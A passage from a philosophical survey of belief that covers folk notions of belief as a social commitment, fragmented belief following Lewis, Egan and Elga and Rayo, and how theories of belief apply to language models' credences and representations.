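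Study 2 tested the reverse inference, from how a belief is worded to how its holder treats evidence. Its 723 participants read about two people, Alex and Blaine, who tell a survey company that they accept the same claim, for example that there is alien life on Earth. Alex asserts it flatly while Blaine gives it a 98% chance, or Alex "believes" it while Blaine "thinks" it, or Alex "decided to believe" it while Blaine "decided whether to believe" it. Participants judged which of the two was more likely to change their mind in response to evidence, to have followed the evidence, and to care most about accuracy, on a scale from −3 (definitely Alex) to 3 (definitely Blaine). The average rating favoured Blaine on every question for every contrast. The contrast between "think" and "believe" shifted the rating for changing one's mind by 1.5 points but the rating for caring about accuracy by only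 0.4.

Certainty is a more serious worry, because participants rated Alex as more certain by at least a point, and people who are certain are harder to persuade. Vesga and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included certainty and tested its predictions. If those predictions were for the actual participants, the check is weak, because an ordinary linear model's average prediction equals the average of the ratings it was fitted to.

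Study 3 controls for certainty better. Its 740 participants were given the same pairs of characters, told that one of them had later done something, and asked to guess which one. Some actions succeed only if the belief is true, such as donating $1,000 anonymously to research on threats from aliens. Others send a message whether or not the belief is true, such as becoming a spokesperson for a group of alien enthusiasts. Since the characters were the same for both kinds of action, a general impression that Alex was surer could not by itself explain a difference between them. Participants thought Alex was more likely than Blaine to do either, but their guesses were closer to Blaine for the donation than for the public role, by 0.76 points when Blaine had given a probability, 0.91 when he had "decided whether to believe" and 0.57 when he "thinks". All three differences remained after adjusting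 for certainty. Part of the effect may come from speaking style, since someone who speaks emphatically to a survey company also sounds like someone who would speak for a group.

Vesga and colleagues leave open whether people have two notions of belief or one notion that comes in degrees. The three ways of describing a belief correlate only modestly across participants, so people may distinguish beliefs along several dimensions instead of sorting them into two kinds. The conference paper *Evidence for distinct cognitive attitudes of belief in theory of mind* (2024) also reports differences in word choice and in the use of probabilities, but it uses some of the same data, so it does not count as a replication.

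People might also have a single notion of belief and recognise that loyalty can distort beliefs. Adam's attitude to John would then be an ordinary belief distorted by loyalty. Vesga and colleagues object that people often regard loyalty and morality as good reasons for believing something, which would be strange if people saw these influences as distortions. But this approval does not show that people have a second notion of belief. A parent can think it right that a referee's mother judges all his decisions favourably, and still think that hers is an ordinary belief distorted by love.

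### Belief as a social commitment

Westra (2023), in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, also thinks people have two concepts of belief, but he distinguishes them by what people use them for. He compares two believers. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, tells an interviewer during Biden's presidency that Trump is still running the government.

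If Sally comes back and looks in the box, we conclude that we were wrong about what she believed, but we don't blame her for looking in the right place. George's fellow believers, however, are likely to accuse him of disloyalty if he admits that Trump is not the president, because their expectation about him was partly a demand.

Westra calls the concept we apply to Sally *epistemic belief* and the one George's friends apply to him *symbolic belief*. We use epistemic belief mainly to predict and interpret behaviour. Symbolic belief also helps us predict which rallies George will attend, but Westra thinks its main function is to regulate people. When George professes the belief, he presents himself as a reliable member of the group, and the others then hold him to it and may call him a hypocrite if he falls short. Almost any content can take on this role. Westra notes that who won more votes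 in an American election was once a plain matter of fact, but after 2020 it became a test of loyalty among Republicans.

This account fits the experiments well. A public commitment works better without a percentage attached, people can decide to make one, and it should show up more in public acts than in anonymous ones. But none of this requires George to have a special kind of mental state. The distinction could lie in how people attribute beliefs, just as the same banknote can be a gift or a loan depending on what people may later demand.

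Westra takes no position on whether there are two attitudes or one, and argues that philosophers on either side should expect two folk concepts. If there are two attitudes, people who failed to distinguish them would keep making bad predictions. If there is one, some beliefs still resist evidence and have little effect on action, for instance because people protect the beliefs they identify with, and a second concept would help people keep track of those beliefs. Westra adds that using these concepts may change the people they are applied to. If a community rewards its members for professing something year after year, their habits of thought may come to fit the role, and symbolic belief could then be a real social kind even if psychologists find only one attitude.

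### From kinds of attribution to kinds of belief

Van Leeuwen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that their results from five countries are "most parsimoniously explained" by two distinct attitudes that people are aware of. Vesga and colleagues call their evidence for two attitudes "indirect", and Heiphetz and colleagues acknowledge that one could accept their claim about words but reject the one about minds.

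The indirect support is stronger the more surprising the folk distinction would be if there were only one attitude. Heiphetz and colleagues say that the one-attitude view does not rule out a difference in word choice but gives no reason to expect it. Suppose someone is 50% confident that there are two attitudes, and thinks that people would draw the distinction with probability 0.9 if there are two and 0.45 if there is one. Learning that people do draw it should raise her confidence in two attitudes to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.45), or 67%. If Westra convinces her that the probability given one attitude is about 0.8, her confidence should rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

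Holding content fixed only partly closes this gap. People describe the two Adams differently, so their distinction is not simply about content, but this does not show that attitude explains how real believers differ. Levy holds in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* that content often explains it. If so, people could have learned from creeds and conspiracy theories that some beliefs function oddly, formed a concept for them, and then applied it to a fictional Adam whose belief has ordinary content. All these experiments measure what participants say about characters in sentences and stories. A more direct test would have participants attribute one kind of belief or the other to real people, and check whether these attributions predict what those people do better than the believers' confidence and the content of the belief do.

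### Borrowing the everyday word

A researcher who sets out to measure what someone "believes", in the everyday sense, may not have specified what she is measuring. Westra describes a case from an experiment on knowledge and belief by Buckwalter, Rose and Turri. Karen's parents raised her to believe that the sun goes round the earth. In her physics class she answers questions about the solar system correctly, but she remains ambivalent. Given stories like this one, people were more willing to agree that the character "on some level thinks" the claim is true than that she "believes" it. An exam would indicate that Karen believes the earth goes round the sun, but asking what she really believes might not. Neither result would be mistaken, since the two methods measure different things.

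Questions put to language models have the same ambiguity. Asking for a probability assumes the epistemic kind of belief, while a question that begins "Do you believe" could elicit either a report of what the model takes to be true or a profession of what its developers have trained it to stand for. The two are unlikely to differ on the volume of Lake Baikal, because an answer about that doesn't express loyalty to anyone. They could easily differ on whether the model is conscious or whether its developer is trustworthy, so a method that works on claims about lakes may fail on the claims that safety researchers care about most. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by specifying what the state they are looking for should do, for example that it should change with the evidence and guide choices that succeed only if the claim is true.

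## One attitude divided into fragments

Even if belief is a single kind of attitude, people may not have all their beliefs available at once. Some philosophers therefore divide belief into fragments, and they draw much of their evidence from contradictions that people fail to notice in their own beliefs.

### Nassau Street and the railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis says he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the angle between the street and the railway was at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees. So the three beliefs could not all be true, though any two of them could be true together.

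Lewis explains this by saying that his beliefs formed two overlapping fragments. One contained his belief about the street's direction, the other contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were parallel. He used different fragments in different situations and never reasoned from both at once. When he put them together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

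In standard logic a contradiction implies every proposition, so if people believed whatever followed from their beliefs taken together, anyone with one unnoticed contradiction would believe everything. Lewis avoids this by counting a proposition among his beliefs only if it is true according to a single fragment. He therefore believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, since neither fragment contained all three.

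### What a single map leaves out

The view that fragmentation replaces goes back to Frank Ramsey, who described belief as a map by which we steer. Philosophers often represent the map as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, that the person has not ruled out. She believes a proposition if it is true in all of them. Others use a credence function, which assigns each proposition a degree of belief in accordance with the laws of probability. Either way, a single set or function has to explain everything the person does because of her beliefs. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes the beliefs in such a model as "always on".

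Egan's first problem for this model is failed recall. If someone asks Lucille for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. If they ask whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both answers depend on the same piece of information. A high credence that the name was Gretl explains why she says yes but not why she can't recall the name, and a low credence explains why she can't recall it but not why she says yes.

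People also fail to use what they know when they make plans. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. Someone who slaps their forehead when the computer fails to start already knew that computers need power. But to explain the walk upstairs, we need a belief state according to which the computer would probably start.

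Other cases involve skills that people cannot put into words. Egan adapts one from Robert Stalnaker, in which Ron plays expert chess but gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. Similarly, competent cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left, but when they explain how they turn, most say that they steer right.

Egan argues that a single map containing contradictions would not match how Lewis behaved. In Egan's elaboration of the case, Lewis points across the street when someone asks him on Nassau Street which way is north, and along the track when someone asks him on the train. He does not act as if Princeton were geometrically impossible. He follows a different consistent map in each place, so Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's suggestion that belief is more like an atlas than a single map.

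A simpler explanation might be that Lucille only comes to believe the name was Gretl when she hears the question. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, consider this explanation for a man who can give his neighbour's flat number from her name but not her name from the number. Something about his state before the question must explain why he answers so quickly. If it is a memory that only some questions bring back, a description of his mind still has to specify which information is available for which question.

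### A table of tasks

Elga and Rayo describe a person's state with an *access table*, which lists the information she can use in each kind of situation. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they give each row its own coherent credence function. Here is a table for Lewis, in which the numbers and the third task are invented. For simplicity, suppose he is sure that the street and the railway each run either north–south or east–west.

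| Task | Nassau Street runs east–west | The street and the railway are parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Finding north from Nassau Street | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Finding north from the train | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Sketching the town at home | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Elga and Rayo's rule for rational choice is to take the option with the highest expected value according to the row for the current task. On Nassau Street, Lewis should point across the street, since he is 95% confident that this direction is north or south. On the train, he should point along the track. In that situation, he has credence 0.95 that the street runs north–south and 0.95 that the railway is parallel to it, so his credence that both are true is at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.9.

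For all three tasks, he believes that the street and the railway are parallel. When he is on the street, he believes that it runs east–west; when he is on the train, he believes that it does not; and when he is at home, he has no opinion. His three credences average 0.5, but if he had a single credence of 0.5, we would expect him to hesitate in all three places, and he hesitates only at home.

We may still want to say what Lewis believes without mentioning a task. By his own criterion, he believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment, so he believes both that the street runs east–west and that it does not. Elga and Rayo consider this too simple, and suggest that it is appropriate to say someone believes a proposition if her table predicts enough of the behaviour that ordinary people associate with that belief. Lewis clearly passes this test for the belief that the street and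 the railway are parallel. There may be no good answer to the question of which direction he believes the street runs.

The table also shows that a divided store can produce several values for one proposition. Lewis has three credences about the street's direction, but only one about whether the street and the railway are parallel.

### In-between believing

Schwitzgebel treats belief as a matter of dispositions and would describe the same mixture without fragments. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, look there when she wants one, offer one to a thirsty guest and feel surprised if there is none. Someone with only some of these dispositions may be in between believing it and not believing it, with no further fact about whether she really believes it. Lewis would be in between in this way about whether Nassau Street ran east–west.

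This description does not say which dispositions he had. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a beardless face. Another witness does the reverse. Both are in between believing and not believing that the perpetrator had a beard, but a detective preparing a line-up needs to know which of them will pick bearded men. She can find this in an access table. Schwitzgebel could also provide it by listing each witness's dispositions, and Egan thinks it an interesting question how different the two accounts are.

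The two accounts differ more clearly when behaviour serves no goal. A row in an access table predicts what a person will choose given her information and desires. Trembling would not help the visitor on the glass skywalk get what she wants, whatever information she had, and Elga and Rayo concede that their tables may not suit some cases of alief. Schwitzgebel counts feelings among the dispositions relevant to belief, so he can treat the trembling as one way in which she falls short of believing that she is safe.

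### Fragments by subject matter

Mugg divides beliefs by "domain of content", or subject matter, instead of by task. He describes the father in the Gospel of Mark as both believing and not believing that Jesus can heal his son. This description sounds contradictory only because it leaves out the fragments. The father believes it in one fragment and not in another, just as it can be raining in Leeds and not in York.

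Many psychologists would explain conflicts like the father's by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Mugg argues instead that people have one reasoning system with adjustable settings, like the sliders on a soundboard. A passenger on a late train may conclude at once that he will miss his connection. He can then reach the opposite conclusion by redoing the reasoning with the exact times, or by considering that he has usually caught such trains. Someone could presumably connect two fragments in the same way, by bringing in further beliefs.

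But subject matter cannot explain every case. Ron's moves and his advice both concern chess strategy, and Lucille's two questions are about the same child's name. If fragments correspond to subjects, each mismatch lies within one fragment and needs another explanation. The father's case raises a similar difficulty, because both sides of his conflict concern whether Jesus can heal his son. Perhaps the proposition belongs to two subjects, such as Jesus's powers and the course of the illness, and he reaches a different conclusion when he thinks about each.

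### What makes something a fragment

Egan lists questions, tasks, physical locations and incoming stimuli among the things that might determine which fragment a person uses. Location alone is not enough, because Ron plays well and advises badly in the same room at the same time.

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the divisions psychology offers are the wrong ones for drawing boundaries between fragments. For example, psychologists widely accept that people store what they know about animals in a separate system from what they know about tools. But within the animal system, a picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses and none about spiders. Someone could believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid, and never notice the contradiction because different cues bring these beliefs to mind. A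 fragmentation theorist would have to put them in different fragments, although they all belong to one memory system.

Elga and Rayo reply that the rows of an access table need not correspond to parts of the mind. Decision theorists assign someone a credence of 1/3 in rain without claiming that her brain contains a sentence about rain labelled "1/3". Leaving the mind's structure open lets us say that two creatures with very different brains have the same information available for the same task. But the table only shows when Lewis uses each map, not what in his mind makes him switch. Egan reports that other fragmentation theorists, including Bendana and Mandelbaum, require fragments to match the mind's structure, and they need a more direct answer to Norby.

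### Whether the model can fit any behaviour

Norby mainly objects that fragments explain nothing. Suppose we say that Lewis acts as if the street runs east–west whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. If "active" just means "guiding his behaviour", we have only restated the behaviour we wanted to explain. To make the claim informative, we have to say what activates the fragment. Norby thinks that once we know this, for instance which cues bring which memories to mind, we no longer need to mention fragments.

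Elga and Rayo try to avoid triviality by limiting how finely a theorist may divide the tasks. The rows should be fine enough to capture as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, and coarse enough to describe it systematically. Suppose we ask Lewis ten times whether Nassau Street runs east–west, five times on the street and five times on the train. If each question has its own row, every one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers fits some table. If there is one row for the street and one for the train, and he must give the same answer whenever he uses the same row, only 2² = 4 sequences fit. If he then says yes every time on the street and no every time on the train, the two-row table has passed a test it could easily have failed, provided we chose the rows before hearing the answers.

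Norby also argues that the theory cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose a woman says the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. Her listener knows the tooth is not gold but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. For a few minutes he acts as if the tooth is gold. If guiding behaviour in some circumstances were enough for belief, he would believe the tooth is gold.

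Elga and Rayo can deny this, because their test requires more of the behaviour typical of belief, and the listener would not offer to buy the tooth for its gold. But the stricter test might also rule out Lewis's belief about the street's direction, which guided him only in some places. We could add that the listener knowingly sets aside what he thinks about the tooth, whereas Lewis on Nassau Street set nothing aside, but that difference does not concern how widely each state guides behaviour. Likewise, a creed that affects people only in church might be an ordinary belief in a restricted fragment or an attitude of a different kind.

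### How much each fragment contains

A further objection is that the theory still attributes too many beliefs to people. In the versions that Stalnaker and Elga and Rayo defend, each fragment works like a small unified model, so a person believes everything that follows from what a fragment contains. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* applies this objection to Lewis's example. The fragment he uses on Nassau Street implies that the railway does not run north–south, but he may never have drawn this conclusion and might not agree with it even while standing on the street.

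Proofs raise the same difficulty. A credence function *q* respects the step from *A* to *B* if it gives *B* at least as much credence as *A*. If *q* respects the steps from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, then *q*(*A*) ≤ *q*(*B*) ≤ *q*(*C*), so it also respects the step from *A* to *C*. Elga and Rayo use this to argue against a single credence function, even an incoherent one. If a student's function respected every obvious step in a long proof, it would respect the whole proof, including results she cannot see. They therefore let different steps become available in different rows as her attention moves. According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Bjerring and Tang object that two obvious steps may be available in the same row, and that the student should then see at once where they lead, but often does not.

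*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes that limits on mental processing explain these failures. A student can have all the premises in a single belief state and lack the time or attention to work out the conclusion. Stalnaker accepted that some information is out of reach for computational reasons and not because of fragmentation. This explains unfinished proofs well, but it is less complete for Egan's version of Lewis, who did not just miss a conclusion but confidently pointed north in two incompatible directions. Explaining his case also requires that the street bring one belief to mind and the train another, which is close to what Lewis meant by fragments. On either explanation, the one-store assumption is false because some of Lewis's beliefs were not available together.

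### Rationality within and across fragments

In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker suggests that a person's actions can all be rational if each follows from a coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guides them all. Elga and Rayo's rule for choice is similar, since it tests an action against one row at a time.

But actions that are rational individually can guarantee a loss together. Suppose Lewis also bets according to the rows in his table. On Nassau Street, he would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the street runs east–west, because his credence there is 0.95. On the train, he would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the street does not run east–west. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he spends $1.80 to receive $1 and is certain to lose 80 cents, even though each purchase is rational according to the row he uses.

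This suggests that requirements of rationality also apply across fragments. Elga and Rayo think rationality often requires people to follow trains of thought that make their beliefs more unified. It does not require complete unity, which on their account would mean knowing every logical truth.

Egan doubts that more unity is always better. If the evidence strongly supports a proposition, a person who believes it in one fragment and has no opinion in another is better off than a person who disbelieves it throughout. Fragmentation can also limit the damage from beliefs that people form unreliably but cannot avoid forming. And someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need her beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick, as long as she can use them when she goes there.

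New evidence is another difficulty, because we cannot assume that it affects every fragment. If it did, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to explain how Lucille came to know the name for one question but not for the other. Egan concludes that a complete model has to specify which evidence affects which fragments, and he leaves open when it is rational for evidence to affect only some of them.

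In *Fragmented justification*, Pillin (2026) argues that the same evidence can justify a proposition relative to one fragment but not another, because a person's focus, goals and accessible information differ between fragments. She applies this to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Both beliefs seem reasonable, because an author who is 99% confident in each of 100 independent claims should be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, confident that all of them are true. Pillin holds that inconsistent beliefs like these can be rational when they are in separate fragments.

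Egan also asks how divided a person can be before it makes more sense to speak of two people. Lewis could combine his two maps, and when he did, he corrected them. But if one set of beliefs guided a man's actions by day and an unconnected set guided them at night, we might reasonably conclude that two agents were taking turns with one body.

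## What theories of belief require of a language model

Lewis's contradictory maps of Princeton are no reason to deny that he had beliefs about the town, but a similar division in a language model can look like a reason to deny that it has any beliefs. We can call this reasoning the *argument from unity*. It has three premises.

1. To say that a system believes a proposition is to say that one of its states plays the whole role of belief: evidence forms the state, the system uses it in inference, and it guides both assertion and action.
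2. If different states play different parts of this role, no state plays the whole.
3. In a language model, different states may play the different parts.

The claim that a language model believes something may be false, or there may be no fact about which of several states the claim describes. In the Lake Baikal case, one state might lead the model to answer "True" and another to decline the bet.

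The third premise is only that the parts may be separate, so the argument raises a doubt that experiments could remove. The second premise depends on how we count states, though it looks trivial. Someone could group the state behind the answers with the state behind the bets and call the pair one state. This would help only if the two changed together, so that evidence against the claim altered both and they worked like two copies of one belief.

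Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method of looking inside the model for a representation that has the standard functions of belief, and not those of desire or intention. A researcher who finds one concludes that it is a belief, which treats having those functions as sufficient for being a belief. The argument from unity also needs having them to be necessary, and some theories of belief deny that.

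### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that belief depends on what is inside the believer's head, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) puts it. On a typical version, someone believes that the pills are in the left drawer if she has an inner representation with that content and uses it in the way characteristic of belief. Representationalists can accept the first premise.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models at least have internal representations, because the models' internal states meet five conditions drawn from different theories of representation. The conditions are that a state carries information about the world, helps cause behaviour, takes part in recognisable reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it represents, and results from some process of selection.

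Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists did not describe the rules or the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise, but the model learned to give high probability to legal moves. Researchers could use probes on its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board. Whether the activations carry information about the board depends on the definition of carrying information. The philosopher Fred Dretske required a state to make the fact certain, given suitable background conditions. Others require only that it make the fact more probable, and the Othello result fits this weaker definition more easily.

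Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that language models have representations, but that belief also requires stable dispositions to act. The way models play games suggests that they form plans to achieve goals, but it is unclear from the data whether their outputs are stable enough for planning to be the best explanation. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave open whether models have beliefs. They contrast their approach with that of Cappelen and Dever, who argue directly that models have beliefs because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

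Meeting the five conditions does not answer the argument from unity, because the evidence comes from studies of different representations, including those of game boards, colours and directions. Goldstein and Levinstein can fairly use different studies for their purpose, since each theory sets its own condition. But under the first premise, a single state, such as the one that represents Lake Baikal as the larger body of water, must do everything a belief does.

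The meaning of "a single state" is also unclear. Goldstein and Levinstein identify the representations with activations, which a model computes anew in each conversation, rather than with its lasting weights. The three conversations about Lake Baikal therefore each have their own state. At most, these states are of the same type, such as activations lying in the same direction, because the same weights produce them. Similarly, one lasting memory in a person can produce many passing thoughts.

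A representationalist who accepts the first premise needs the one-value assumption, because the recurring state has to represent the claim in the same way each time. She needs the one-store assumption only for one belief at a time. The belief about Lake Baikal has to be available for both answers and bets, but the model does not have to be able to combine it with everything else it believes. She also needs either the one-attitude assumption or a separate role for each kind of belief. The one-holder assumption matters because the state and the behaviour it guides should belong to the same thing. Goldstein and Levinstein say that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about action primarily concern the chatbot built on it.

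### Interpretationism

Interpretationists do not require any particular inner state. According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), they hold roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is simpler than the alternatives and accurately predicts what the system would do in a wide range of circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* notes that Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, also requires the hypothesis to explain the behaviour better than treating the system as a physical object or an artifact does.

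Suppose researchers offer a model five bets on the same claim. Each bet loses one point if the claim is false, and the bets gain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points respectively if it is true. The model refuses the first two and accepts the others. A credence of 0.3 and a desire for points predict all five choices, because the second bet is worth taking only if the credence is above one third, and the third only if it is above one quarter. An interpreter can therefore say that the model has a credence of about 0.3 without knowing how the model computes its choices.

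Suppose also that the model outputs "60%" when asked about this claim. If its stated credences in unlikely claims are regularly about twice those that explain its bets, the interpreter can add that the model overstates its credence in such claims, and this one addition explains many reports. If its reports have no regular relation to its bets, the interpreter must explain each report separately. The explanation then becomes as complicated as the behaviour, which removes the reason for attributing beliefs.

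Interpretationists reject the first premise but face a similar argument about behaviour. They need one assignment of beliefs and desires to explain what the system does, and a model's behaviour may be too inconsistent for that. Smolin and Wilder conclude that talk of beliefs is not necessarily a productive way to view early language models, but that highly capable models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well.

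An interpreter who assigns beliefs to explain behaviour normally makes the one-value and one-store assumptions, because a rational agent uses everything it believes. She could instead follow Elga and Rayo and assign different credences for different tasks, but each extra task makes the explanation more complex. She also has to know whose behaviour she is explaining. She needs the one-attitude assumption to some extent, because she attributes the kind of belief that combines with desire to produce rational action. A creed that someone professes but does not act on would need separate treatment.

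### Dispositionalism and superficialism

Schwitzgebel's account of belief as a pattern of dispositions is a form of dispositionalism. Narrow versions of dispositionalism count only dispositions to observable behaviour, while wide versions also count dispositions towards other states, such as feelings. *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents, which use a language model to choose actions, have beliefs and desires on all viable narrow versions and all viable forms of interpretationism. On many of these theories, simpler systems that produce no language also have beliefs.

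In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel calls his account of belief a form of *superficialism*, the view that belief depends entirely on some set of readily observed facts. He counts conscious experience, behaviour and dispositions to enter further mental states among these facts, but not brain states or the fine details of how the mind processes information.

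He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. We still call someone an extravert if one mechanism makes her accept invitations and another makes her talk to strangers. If belief is like extraversion, the first premise of the argument from unity is false.

Schwitzgebel imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who would both say that plaid dungarees are hideous, refuse to wear them and feel revolted at the sight of them. Their minds work differently, so a philosopher might say that Trina "believes" this and Jordan "schmelieves" it. Anyone buying them birthday presents would have more use for a word that covers both cases. Schwitzgebel thinks that "believe" was, or should have been, that word.

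Critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find this unscientific, because psychologists study the mechanisms behind behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that defining belief by human mechanisms would give us a theory of belief in humans or mammals, when we want one that could also apply to aliens and machines.

Superficialists can still care about mechanisms, because they require the pattern of dispositions to hold robustly in many situations. If separate states guide a model's answers and its choices, new evidence might change the answers but not the choices, and the pattern would no longer hold. A single state is one explanation of why the dispositions stay consistent, so finding one would be evidence of belief, even though on this view belief does not consist in having one.

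Schwitzgebel can also accept part of the argument's conclusion, because on his view the Lake Baikal model, with its mixed dispositions, would be in between believing the claim and not believing it. His view requires something that has the dispositions and some understanding of which pattern counts as believing the claim. It does not require the one-store or one-value assumption, since if either fails, the pattern is only less complete.

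### Quasi-belief and belief*

Neutral terms such as "quasi-belief" are meant to let researchers describe language models without entering these disputes. Chalmers says a system quasi-believes a proposition if we can interpret its behaviour, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes the proposition. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. He points out that most philosophers do not think such behaviour is sufficient for belief.

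Calling a state a quasi-belief sets aside whether it is a real belief, or even mental. Chalmers's example is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which can quasi-believe that the flat has a certain shape if it has a map. If the robot uses one map for everything it does, its quasi-beliefs about the flat are more unified than Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. Whether a state is unified is a separate question, which the term does not set aside.

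In the Lake Baikal case, we can interpret the model's answers as showing belief and its refusal to bet as showing disbelief. An "appropriate scheme" must classify the model as quasi-believing the claim, quasi-disbelieving it, or doing neither. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour can support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model is too inconsistent to have any on some subjects. That is reasonable, but it makes quasi-belief depend on the consistency that is in question in the argument from unity. The term "quasi-belief" also assumes the role that interpreters ordinarily give to belief. Unless the scheme distinguishes further roles, a creed the model recites and a fact it uses will either both count as quasi-beliefs or both fail to count.

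Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a single prompt, such as an instruction to act as a villain, can instantly invert a model's quasi-beliefs. He concludes that what we are describing is only a prediction that depends heavily on context. But a villain who plans to poison a well still has to treat arsenic as poisonous. The prompt may reverse what the model seems to want and what it tells its victims while leaving most of its factual quasi-beliefs in place. To support the objection, Congdon would need prompts that also change what the model relies on when it plans.

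Schwitzgebel's term is "belief*", pronounced like "belief" if one forgets the asterisk. It covers the behavioural part of belief and leaves out consciousness. This matters for his own theory, on which something with no conscious experience could be at best an in-between believer. A language model believes* that cobalt is two elements to the right of manganese in the periodic table if it meets roughly these conditions:

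- It consistently says so, or something equivalent, when asked.
- It frequently says so, or something consistent with it, when the fact is relevant to other things it writes.
- It rarely denies the fact, or its obvious consequences, or professes ignorance.
- It commonly draws obvious conclusions from the fact when these matter to what it will write.
- It continues to do all this unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

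In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet this question. It first answered iron, then gave iron the atomic number 27, and finally listed the elements and answered cobalt. He judged that models of that time generally failed his conditions but did well on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Newer models may not generally fail his conditions.

These conditions describe one role that includes evidence, inference and assertion, though they specify nothing about inner states. They also partly cover bets, since a model that declines a bet in writing produces text to which the claim is relevant. Schwitzgebel allows exceptions because he requires an attribution of belief* only to be good enough for the purpose at hand. A hospital robot might always fetch the pills from the left drawer but tell visitors they are in the right one. A nurse who needs the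 pills can say that the robot believes* they are in the left drawer, but a visitor who relies on what it says cannot use that description to predict its answers. So belief* does not need the one-value assumption for every purpose, but anyone who attributes it has to specify the purpose.

### Whether researchers mean it literally

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about researchers who attribute credences to models.

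Keeling and Street's *semantic* claim is that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean this literally. When researchers attribute a credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they can't just be talking about which word the model is likely to produce next, because the credence concerns a film. Many of them also want to train honest models, and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. This suggests that they aren't just describing a number that is useful whether or not it reflects the model's confidence. According to Keeling and Street, researchers also assume that a model's credences are the same kind of mental state as a person's, with the same role in explaining behaviour. If so, they make something like the one-attitude assumption and extend it from people to machines.

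The *metaphysical* claim is that models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. A model that navigates a simulated room by typed commands and then describes the room may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may have learned statistical patterns in language that suffice for the task. Probes can detect truth better than chance, but the underlying attitude need not be belief. Keeling and Street note that a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength correlated with truth. Even a belief-like state need not come in degrees.

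Finally, their *epistemic* claim is that the usual methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them. One proposal they reject divides the probability of an affirmative reply by the total probability of affirmative and negative replies. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, independently defend almost the same formula. If *a* is the total probability of all the ways of assenting after the question "Is it the case that *p*?", and *d* is the total probability of all the ways of dissenting, then the model's credence in *p* is

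*cr*(*p*) = *a* / (*a* + *d*).

Suppose, after this question about Lake Baikal, a model gives 45% probability to "yes" and its equivalents, 5% to "no" and its equivalents, and 50% to hedges such as "probably". The formula gives a credence of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Keeling and Street object that "probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine its probability with that of "yes" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedges out because they want to ask whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence, which would be partly circular if those expressions helped determine the credence. This is a good reason for the definition, but it does not show that a state with the value 0.9 guides anything else the model does.

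Keeling and Street note that models give different probabilities when researchers reword a question, for instance from whether Fincher made the film to whether it is true that he made it. The formula yields one value for each claim because it specifies one form of question. Hofweber and colleagues say the formula measures what they call "revealed belief" and would not work for a model that can lie.

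### Coherence within one body of belief

Hofweber and colleagues mainly ask whether models ought to be coherent. Their answer starts from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If someone falsely believes that she is the head chef at a French restaurant, her belief is defective, but imagining the same thing isn't defective just because it's false.

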